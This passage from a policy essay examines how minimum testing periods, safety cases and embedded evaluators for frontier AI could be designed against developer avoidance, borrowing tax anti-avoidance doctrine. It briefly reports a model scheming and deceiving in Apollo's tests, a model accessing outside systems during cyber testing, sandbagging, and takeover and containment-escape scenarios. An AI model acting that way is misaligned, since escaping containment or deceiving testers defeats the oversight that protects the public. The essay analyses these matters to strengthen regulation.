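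The clause is more lenient towards developers than section 7701(o) is towards taxpayers, because the regulator has to prove both the loss of testing and the purpose. If the loss alone were enough, a developer whose testers lost a fortnight to a hardware failure could be accused of avoidance. Paragraph 3 treats planned steps as one arrangement, as American courts do under the related step transaction doctrine. Its exception resembles a proposal in Choi's *The substantive canons of tax law* to treat anti-abuse doctrines as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut.

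The clause also applies only against avoidance, so it cannot excuse a developer from the sixty-day minimum. A developer that completed excellent tests in fifty days could not use it to claim that it had met the rule's purpose and that the other ten days were unnecessary.

In the earlier example, the company with the 1 March checkpoint put its finished version to work on 30 April, after the sixty days had passed. Nobody disputes the dates. The regulator would have to prove two things.

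The regulator would first have to show that testers had much less opportunity than sixty days should have given them. Access logs would show that they had the finished version for five days. The company would reply that they had been studying the model since March and needed only to check what had changed. The regulator could answer by running the same tests on both versions. If the April version could, say, find software flaws that the March version could not, the earlier work would not have covered the danger. If the two performed alike, the case would probably fail.

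Purpose is harder to prove, because nearly every developer does post-training and starting tests early is good practice. The regulator would need to show that the company chose 1 March so that the testing period would end while the real model was still in training. A February schedule with both dates on it would be strong evidence, particularly if a manager had asked how late the engineers could keep training without restarting the period. Dr Patel's case included emails of that sort. But if the company had meant to stop training on 1 March and resumed only because testers found a fault, the regulator would fail to prove purpose, even though the public would be no safer. An ordinary rule about which version to test has to deal with that case.

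If the regulator proved both points, only five days would count. The company would have to stop using the model in its research for another 55 days, from 30 April until 24 June. Wang's filing system would have produced the same end date without requiring proof of intent.

### Uncertainty, discretion and delay

Developers would object that they could not tell in advance what the clause forbids. American taxpayers have the same complaint about the economic substance doctrine. They have long asked for an "angel list" of transactions that are safe from it, and Hodes and Silva observe that the IRS has never published one. A careful AI company that was unsure what the clause forbids might avoid sensible arrangements, such as testing checkpoints early, in case they looked suspicious later.

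HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) goes further to answer this objection by bringing together HMRC's guidance and the panel's opinions, with the taxpayers' names removed, so that others can see which arrangements are acceptable. An AI regulator could do the same, although there are so few frontier developers that it would be hard to hide whose model an opinion concerned. The regulator could state in its guidance, for instance, that testing a checkpoint early is always acceptable provided the developer then repeats certain tests on the final version. Advance rulings would also help.

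The clause also need not give up the savings that Kaplow attributes to rules, since most decisions would still depend on the number. In the invented example used earlier, the rule saved 75 units a year. If two decisions a year led to disputes under the clause, at an extra 20 units each, 35 units would remain. Four such disputes a year would eliminate the saving. This estimate leaves out what developers would spend on legal advice about arrangements that nobody ever challenged.

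Official discretion is a more serious worry, because a general clause could allow some of the favouritism that fixed minimums prevent. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) reports that three outside briefs in *Liberty Global* objected, much as Judge Eid did, that the ruling would let the IRS challenge routine transactions that comply with the code. A regulator with a similar power over AI could delay one company's model by weeks while its rivals released theirs.

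An independent panel is the obvious safeguard, but its independence depends on its members. When Britain set up its panel, Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that members from tax firms and big companies would tolerate avoidance more than the public does. The twelve opinions for HMRC suggest that this fear was exaggerated, at least for blatant schemes. An AI panel would have fewer potential members, and many of the people who understand frontier testing work for developers or hope to. HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* also states that HMRC's commissioners appoint the British panel. Because the fear in AI is of favouritism by the government itself, it would be safer for another body, such as a court or a scientific academy, to make some of the appointments.

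Tax experience does least to answer the objection that enforcement would take too long. Gregory dissolved her company in September 1928, and the Supreme Court did not rule on her case until January 1935. Liberty Global carried out its scheme in December 2018 and lost its appeal in April 2026. A developer at the median pace would release about 54 models in that time, so an order might come after people had stopped using the model it concerned.

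The 30-day suspension in paragraph 5 is meant to reduce the problem. Britain has a precedent, since HMRC may give a provisional notice before the panel has considered a case. But a suspension helps only if the regulator learns of the arrangement in time. It could also delay an innocent developer by up to 30 days, more than half the median gap between releases. The legislature could require the regulator to show reasonable grounds first, or to pay compensation if it loses.

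### Stating what a testing period is for

A general anti-avoidance clause works only if people can agree on what the law was for. In *Gregory*, the Court had the word "reorganization" to interpret. In *Liberty Global*, the district court found that Congress had meant to allow the deduction only for certain earnings, and the company did not contest that finding on appeal. An AI developer with a valuable model at stake would probably contest any such finding.

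The purpose of a minimum testing period would often be hard to establish. If a legislature reached sixty days by bargaining, as seems to have happened with the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, a court that asked how much testing those days were meant to secure might find that the legislators had never agreed. Paragraph 1 of the model clause helps by stating a purpose, but "competent testers" and "dangerous abilities" are open to argument. The phrase "substantially less opportunity" at least lets the regulator make a comparison. The regulator can say that five days with the finished version is far less than sixty without having to say how much testing would be enough.

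Some laws will also have more than one purpose. Suppose a legislature set a single sixty-day period both to slow AI research and to ensure that systems are tested. If a developer did no testing on some of those days, it could argue that they still served to slow research, and the regulator could object that they did not serve the law's other purpose. Separate waiting and testing periods would avoid this dispute, even if they ran at the same time, because idle days would count only towards the waiting period.

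## The case for judging safety evidence instead of counting days and staff

A legislature that cannot agree on how much testing a sixty-day minimum should require could instead ask developers for evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Days and staff numbers measure only effort. Suppose testers discover on day three that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. If the rule requires only sixty days of testing, the developer may still put the model to use on day sixty-one, because the rule does not depend on the test results.

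A fixed minimum also applies the same testing period to every model. A small update to a familiar model might need a week of tests, while a model trained in a new way might need four months. A sixty-day minimum would delay the update needlessly and end halfway through testing the new model. A developer that invented a faster test would still have to wait the full sixty days.

Judging safety evidence would also make some avoidance pointless. The company that named its 1 March checkpoint as the model did so to start the sixty days early. If it had needed to show that the version it put to work on 30 April was safe, the early start would have gained it nothing, and a reviewer would have asked why testers had that version for only five days.

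### How a developer builds a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a specific use of a system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a goal. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

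The safety claim changes as a model moves closer to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages. During research, the company contains the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards must also work at a much larger scale and against misuse by outsiders. OpenAI requires a review before staff use the model and another before release.

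Some of the safeguards OpenAI describes could support a simple case for the research stage:

1. The main claim is that training this model will not cause serious harm outside the company.
2. One supporting claim is that the model cannot reach outside systems. The evidence is that frontier training runs have no live internet access, and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.
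3. Another is that staff could stop the model in time if it did get out. The evidence is that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

A reviewer would look for gaps in the evidence. The 35 seconds are counted from the shutdown order, so the case also needs evidence of how quickly someone would notice the problem and give that order. If the monitoring system took six hours to raise an alarm, a fast shutdown would help little. The reviewer might also ask whether the models used to test the containment are as good at escaping as the model inside it.

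A law based on safety cases would need an outside reviewer. Internal review can catch honest mistakes, but a company that wants to release a model soon is a poor final judge of its own case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders recommended safeguards, senior management could approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the decision. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

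### Evaluators inside the company

An outside reviewer who sees only the finished document knows only what the developer put in it. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and commits Anthropic to admitting some of these evaluators. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

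Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to staff. In the earlier example, an embedded evaluator would have known in March that the engineers were still training the model. Without one, a regulator might have learned this only from logs, after the research teams had started using the model.

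The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the team had begun to receive access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports from outside. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads Accenture's side of the partnership. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes pilots that followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

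*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions about Claude without giving Anthropic a veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. Some redaction is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helps with a cyberattack would be useful to attackers. But outsiders can't easily check a published conclusion if the evidence for it is missing. A statute could let the regulator read the unredacted version.

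Anthropic says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the developers it evaluates. A regulator could weaken such ties by collecting a levy from all developers and paying the evaluators itself.

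### Delaying release while internal use continues

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), well before it moved into Anthropic's offices, that testing just before release comes too late for some dangers. Before then, someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue its own aims while the company is using it. METR still considered testing before release necessary, but wanted developers to also test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

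Lifland goes further in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) and argues that delaying only public release may make things worse. In a simplified account of an AI takeover, a company uses a model internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new model, and the catastrophe happens after the release. But the first model may have shaped its successor's aims, so a check at release may come too late to correct them.

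A delay also widens the gap between the models a company has and the models everyone else knows about. The company's research keeps speeding up during the delay, while the public, outside researchers and most of government are still working with older models. Lifland's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released publicly four months later. Lifland thinks it would probably have been better to release it soon after training.

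There are also reasons to delay public release, several of which Lifland raises. Holding back a model that could help with bioweapons or cyberattacks probably reduces misuse in the following weeks or months. Public release also lets rival companies use the model in their own research or train new models on its outputs, which Lifland considers plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing early. And delaying public release might be a political step towards delaying internal use. Lifland tentatively recommends against delaying release without also slowing development and internal use.

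The objection applies equally to a testing period that blocks only release and to a safety case that a developer must present only before release. An evidence rule therefore needs a stage that covers internal use, as OpenAI's reviews do. Amodei's wait and Wang's filing design largely avoid the objection because they restrict internal use.

### Why a 60-day wait adds only 126 days

Another criticism of waits on internal use is that they gain little time. Gould and Bostock estimated delays of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait, using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research.

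Because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, each wait costs them only part of its length. If that model lets them work at speed v₁ and the waiting model would let them work at speed v₂, a wait of W months costs

W × (1 − v₁ ÷ v₂)

months of progress. This formula is a simplification and not the one in the takeoff model, but it shows the main effect. Suppose a company has just trained a model that doubles its research speed, and its next two models will raise the speed to three and four times the original. Suppose also that each new model takes 12 months of work at the original speed. Building three more models would take 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 months without waits. With a two-month wait each time, the losses are 1 month, then about 0.7, then 0.5. The company has waited for six months in total but finishes only about 2.2 months later.

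Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland gets similar results with the group's modelling, in which a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks.

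Lifland also estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. This 42-day delay would achieve much less than a repeated 14-day wait. A rule's effect is hard to judge from the number of days without knowing which work has to stop.

These estimates are evidence against using short waits to slow research, but they have no bearing on whether twenty or sixty days is enough time to test a model. They also don't support choosing safety cases over numerical limits. Lifland disagrees with pacing based on safety cases and wants a longer wait. A different numerical limit might slow research more than a short wait would. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing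 power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

### Selection, skill and capture

A developer that has to present evidence can choose which evidence to present. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) welcomes this admission because a long report may still be incomplete. Selection can mislead even when every reported result is true. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 70% of the time. A developer that runs it once on a dangerous model has a 30% chance of a clean result. If the developer runs five independent versions and reports only the most favourable result, it has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of having a clean result to report.

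Reviewers could require developers to register tests in advance and report all the results. Embedded evaluators could notice tests that never reached the report. These measures would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, but someone would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

This is the approach's weakest point at present. Westover objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerous model, and that problem affects reviewers as much as developers. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. It has also proposed that developers show adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026),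 the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what would count as passing the initial check. OpenAI supports four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Standards for auditors would help, but auditors would still lack a science of risk assessment.

Evaluators can also become too close to the companies they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

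Gyges wrote a month before METR's team began work, and METR's freedom to publish addresses part of the criticism, but not the point about authority. An evaluator who is there at the company's invitation may soften a finding to avoid losing access. A law could guarantee access and prevent a company from dismissing its evaluators. It could also require cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, both of which are in OpenAI's protocols for its pilots. Finding enough qualified people with no ties to the industry would be harder.

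### Giving reviewers time to work

Even skilled and independent reviewers need time. If a developer finishes a long safety case on a Friday and wants to start using the model on Monday, the reviewer can do little more than read it. The developer will press for a quick answer, and the pressure is worse if the reviewer's income or access depends on the developer's goodwill. With a fixed minimum testing period, the reviewer can refuse without the refusal being taken as personal or hostile. At the median gap of 49 days between releases, six evaluators have about 210 working days in total to test each new model, follow training decisions and write reports. If the developer delivered its evidence late, they could lose too many of those days to finish the work.

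A law can therefore require both a minimum period and an accepted safety case, although Wang treats a set time and a condition as alternatives. Suppose the company in the earlier example files its finished version and a complete safety case on 25 April, and the minimum is 28 days. If the reviewer accepts the case on 10 May, the company still waits until 23 May. If the reviewer's questions remain open until 10 June, the company waits until then.

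Embedded evaluators are compatible with any kind of minimum, since they can report whether testers had the right model and enough access during the testing period. Amodei's outline for legislation combines embedded evaluators with a waiting period and with risk assessments each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. A staffing minimum could also apply to the evaluators, so that a company could not comply by admitting only one.

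The two approaches conflict when a developer presents strong evidence before the minimum has ended. Someone who cares only about evidence would let the developer go ahead on 10 May. Supporters of a fixed minimum would refuse, because an exception for strong cases would bring back the judgement and the pressure on reviewers that the minimum was meant to remove. If the period also exists to slow AI research, even a perfect safety case is no reason to shorten it.

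## Which version of a model must be tested

Fixed minimums and safety cases both apply to "a model", but a developer has many saved versions of each model. If a law doesn't specify which version it means, the developer can have one version tested and deploy another. It can also claim that a new version is too similar to an old one to need testing.

No law yet sets a minimum testing period for frontier models, so no developer can have avoided one. In the table, "observed" means a developer has done something of this kind, for whatever reason. "Alleged" means critics have accused a developer of breaking a promise this way, and "anticipated" means only that the wording of a rule or proposal might allow it.

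| Tactic | What the developer could gain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an early checkpoint and using a later one | Training continues while the testing period runs | Observed, but not as a way round a mandate |
| Calling a new model a minor update, or not a frontier model | No new tests or documents | Observed for "not a frontier model"; otherwise anticipated |
| Calling a launch "experimental" | Users get the model before documents are due | Alleged |
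| Splitting training into steps | No single step reaches the trigger | Anticipated |
| Claiming that a model is similar to a tested one | No outside evaluators | Anticipated |
| Adding tools or running time to the same weights | A more capable system keeps its old test results | Anticipated |

### Early checkpoints and special versions

Outside testers often have to start before the final version exists. Google gave outside groups access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, according to its technical report, which miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Google released an updated version that May.

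Early tests can help expose faults in time to fix them. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, a report on the model's abilities and tests, and said that later training had largely fixed the problem. But Apollo's tests of the early version couldn't establish that the released version was safe.

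The clearest case of a developer benefiting from such a difference comes from a popularity ranking. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. It came second. The version Meta had released to the public was later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and LMArena then changed its own rules. In a safety test, a developer would instead have an incentive to submit a version that looks less capable.

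The version on sale may also be well behind the one that the company's own staff use. Brinton used a METR chart to compare the two at Anthropic from late February to late September 2026, and found that the internal versions were ahead by about five points on average on a capability index. In December, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The latest, from November, scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A rule that covered only released versions would have left all three untested.

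Testing a model with its safeguards in place can miss dangerous abilities, because the model may refuse to use them. Testing a version that wasn't trained to refuse reveals more of these abilities, but not whether the safeguards work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely evaluated both versions, and argued that evaluating only one can be misleading. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* recommends also testing a third version, which the developer trains specifically to show how far a dangerous ability can go. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it was doing so.

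The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem better than a rule that names a single checkpoint. It generally defines "model" to include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Evaluators must have adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that gave them only a March checkpoint and then released an April version would have trouble arguing that it had tested the model under this definition.

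### Experimental launches and minor updates

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google had not yet published a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and several experts told TechCrunch that it contained too little detail.

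In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them. The dispute was about publishing test results, and Google's account of its testing may well be accurate. But a testing law that exempted experimental releases would let a company release a model to millions of people before the testing period ended.

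OpenAI used a different label that April to explain why it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. That description was defensible, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time, but the company had still decided for itself which of its models needed a report.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill from July, would leave room for both kinds of label. It would require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a frontier model that is new or has had a "substantial modification". Giving the model to outsiders would not count as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. Outside testers need an exception like this, but a developer might also claim it for a large public preview in which it collects users' feedback. The exception would be harder to misuse if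 it covered only named evaluators under contract.

The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires a new risk assessment. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of the weights and a new feature. They don't include further training that makes the model much more capable, so a developer could argue that such a model was neither new nor substantially modified. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria, which could close this gap.

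Anthropic's past releases show why the baseline matters in a numerical definition of a new model. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces the company's capability index scores for three older models: 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for its successor and 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose a law had required tests after a gain of eight points. If each model were compared with the previous one, the gains of three and seven points would not have triggered tests. Under Wang's baseline, the last model to complete its wait, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have needed tests because it scored ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

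### The EU exemption for similar models

The EU code exempts models from outside evaluation if they are "similarly safe or safer" than a model that already counts as safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the purpose with the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, its large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, they need little extra work. The exemption is sensible because fully testing the smallest model would take evaluators away from the one most likely to be dangerous.

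Under the rules that Samwald and colleagues wrote, a new model qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
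3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is greater.

A developer that wanted to avoid outside evaluation would probably focus on the second condition, because it chooses and runs the benchmarks. Lightweight benchmarks may miss an ability that appears only during long tasks. The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its claim to the EU's AI Office, but it makes the first judgement itself.

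Minor gains could also add up if each exempted model became the reference for the next. A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment. The chapter is unclear about whether a model that skipped outside evaluation under the exemption counts as having completed the full assessment. If it does, such a chain is possible. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

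The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) aimed to make its measures "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention", partly by avoiding unnecessary proxies. The final chapter says signatories should interpret it according to its purpose of assessing and reducing serious risks. The AI Office could cite this instruction against a chain of small exemptions, although it is much weaker than a general anti-avoidance rule.

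### Models below the computing trigger

The FRONTIER Act would cover a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said some of the models were well below the threshold and that recent gains owed much to better algorithms.

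This is an observed gap in coverage, but it doesn't look like avoidance. Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily and has been proposing since June that lawmakers lower the trigger to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The largest models may still be above 10²⁶. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Fable having used more than that.

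The bill would make the gap hard to close later because the Commerce Department could raise the trigger but not lower it, even though better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power each year. A small amendment would be enough to let the department change the trigger in either direction.

The FRONTIER Act addresses the simplest way of splitting up training. It counts the operations used in the original run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" by the developer. Suppose a company spends 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the main run and 0.3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning. Neither step reaches the trigger, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the finished model is covered. The clause would not bring in the smaller Claude models, because Anthropic's figures already include post-training, according to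 backslashN.

The bill also stops a company from avoiding its duties by dividing money between subsidiaries. It places most duties on "large" developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Both figures include affiliates, so a group that spent $600 million through each of two subsidiaries would count as having spent $1.2 billion.

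Every part of the definition of "affiliate" refers to control "through an intermediary", so a parent that owned a subsidiary directly might argue that the two were not affiliates. A court would probably reject such an odd reading, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would avoid the argument.

The other weakness is that the computing clause counts later training that "the developer" applies, without mentioning affiliates. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a second adds 0.2 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning and a third adds another 0.2 × 10²⁶. The third could claim a total of 0.9 × 10²⁶ by counting only the original run and its own work. Including the second subsidiary's work brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The clause should count all training of the weights, whoever did it.

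Even that would leave out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs. A student model trained with 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations could learn much of what a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶ can do. Adding all the teacher's operations to the student's total would also cover many harmless small models, so a capability test would work better.

### Treating several steps as one

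American courts use three tests to decide whether the step transaction doctrine applies to a series of formally separate steps:

- **Binding commitment:** when the first step took place, was someone legally bound to take the later ones?
- **Mutual interdependence:** would the first step have been pointless without the others?
- **End result:** did the parties plan the steps from the outset as parts of one transaction with a particular outcome?

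The three subsidiaries could easily escape the binding commitment test by not signing a contract for the later training. Under the interdependence test, the main run would make sense on its own if the first subsidiary had sold the model to customers for six months, but that would be much harder to argue if it had passed the weights straight to the second subsidiary. For the end result test, a regulator would look for a plan, made before the main run, that described the finished model and divided the work between the three companies.

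In two cases about McDonald's, the outcome depended on the restaurant owners' intentions. In both, the company bought restaurants from franchise owners with its own shares, and the owners sold the shares within months. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), a federal appeals court treated the exchange and the sale as one transaction because the owners had wanted to sell from the start. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the Tax Court treated them as separate after finding that the owners had not intended to sell when they made the exchange.

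Like a general anti-avoidance rule, the doctrine takes evidence and time to apply, whereas a clause that adds up all the training doesn't require a trial or a finding of intent. A sensible approach would be to use such a clause for ordinary cases and keep the three tests for unusual ones, such as a developer that ends a project just below the trigger and restarts it under another name.

### Substantially identical shares

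The US wash sale rule, in section 1091 of the tax code, addresses when two things count as the same. It stops investors from claiming a tax loss on shares they have in effect kept. An investor cannot immediately deduct a loss on shares she sells if she buys "substantially identical" shares within 30 days before or after the sale.

Suppose an investor paid $5,000 for some shares, sells them for $3,000 and buys the same number back ten days later for $3,100. She cannot deduct the $2,000 loss yet. The rule adds it to the cost of the new shares, which becomes $5,100 for tax purposes. She can usually claim the loss when she sells those shares. IRS guidance also counts purchases by her spouse or a company she controls.

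The law gives no formula for "substantially identical". In *Hanlin v. Commissioner* (1939), a federal appeals court held that securities need not match exactly if the differences are too slight to affect how investors behave. Brokers must report a wash sale to the IRS only when the customer buys back a security with the same identification number in the same account, but investors must apply the broader test to everything else.

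The rule works well when an investor sells shares and buys the same ones back the next day, but much less well when the investor buys a near substitute. An investor can replace one broad index fund with another and keep almost the same exposure to the market. The IRS has given little guidance on when two such funds are substantially identical, and investment firms sell automated services based on these swaps.

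An AI law could carry a failed test over to a new version of a model, as the rule carries the loss over to the new shares. Suppose a model fails a safety test, and the developer trains it for another hour and presents it as a new model with no record. If the two versions are substantially identical, the failure should count against the new one until the developer shows that it has fixed the fault.

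The phrase "substantially identical" would be dangerous in a rule about when a developer may skip testing. A broad reading of the phrase makes tax avoidance harder because investors want to show that their new shares are different. The same reading would help developers avoid testing, since they usually want to show that a new version is the same as a tested one. A testing law should therefore define the phrase narrowly and require the developer to prove that the new version meets the definition.

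### Hashes, capabilities and computing power

A hash identifies a set of model weights, roughly as the identification number identifies shares. But any change to the weights changes the hash, so a rule requiring full tests for every new hash would cover even small corrections, including urgent safety fixes. Developers might then delay those fixes.

The hash also stays the same when the developer makes the system more capable without changing the weights. A model that could only answer questions during testing might later get internet access, a long-term memory or permission to work on one task for a week instead of an hour. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training, new tools and more computing power during use as changes that can require an updated risk report. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the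 EU market. A law based on hashes could get a similar result by requiring the developer to file the settings as well. Testers would examine the model with the most tools and the longest running time the developer intended to allow, and any use beyond those limits would need new tests.

Computing power is easy to record but a poor guide to whether two versions are the same, because a small amount of training may add a dangerous ability and a large amount may add very little. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run, is no better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning. In the figures it reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the capability index. A developer that used the similar loss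 to call o3 an update to GPT-4o would be ignoring a difference of 22 points.

Capability is closest to what the legislature cares about, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Sandbagging and selective testing can distort the scores, and so can random variation. Suppose a law treats a version as new if it scores higher than the old one on any of 20 tests, and each test has an independent 5% chance of showing a false increase. An unchanged model would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of counting as new. Requiring a larger increase would reduce false alarms but miss more real gains. An average score would vary less but could hide a large gain in one dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws.

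A capability difference is the best legal definition of a new model, provided that a hash identifies the tested version and computing records show when someone needs to look more closely. A clause could combine them as follows:

1. The developer files a hash of the tested weights, along with the tools, instructions and longest running time that the testers used.
2. The developer may use those weights within those limits without further tests.
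3. Any other version is new unless the developer repeats an agreed set of tests and no dangerous ability exceeds that of the last fully tested version by more than a set margin.
4. If training since the last full test exceeds 1% of the model's total computing power, an outside evaluator runs the repeat tests.

The 1% threshold is an illustration. It determines who runs the repeat tests, not whether the version is new, so a developer that stayed just below it would still have to run the tests itself.

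In the earlier example, the company filed its 1 March checkpoint and continued post-training until 25 April. The April version has a different hash, so the earlier tests do not automatically cover it. Eight weeks of post-training would probably exceed 1% of the total, in which case an outside evaluator would repeat the tests. If those tests showed a material gain, the April version would need its own testing period. Otherwise the company could rely on the March tests. The regulator would not have to prove why the company chose 1 March in either case.

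## What counts as a day of testing

Once a law has settled which version needs testing, it has to say which days count towards the minimum.

### Ways to use up the days

A developer gains most by continuing to train the model while the testing period runs, like the company with the 1 March checkpoint. Some overlap between training and testing is normal. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November, 47 days later. In a later report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that training continued. If a required sixty-day testing period had started with that snapshot, all 47 days would have counted, however much the model changed during them.

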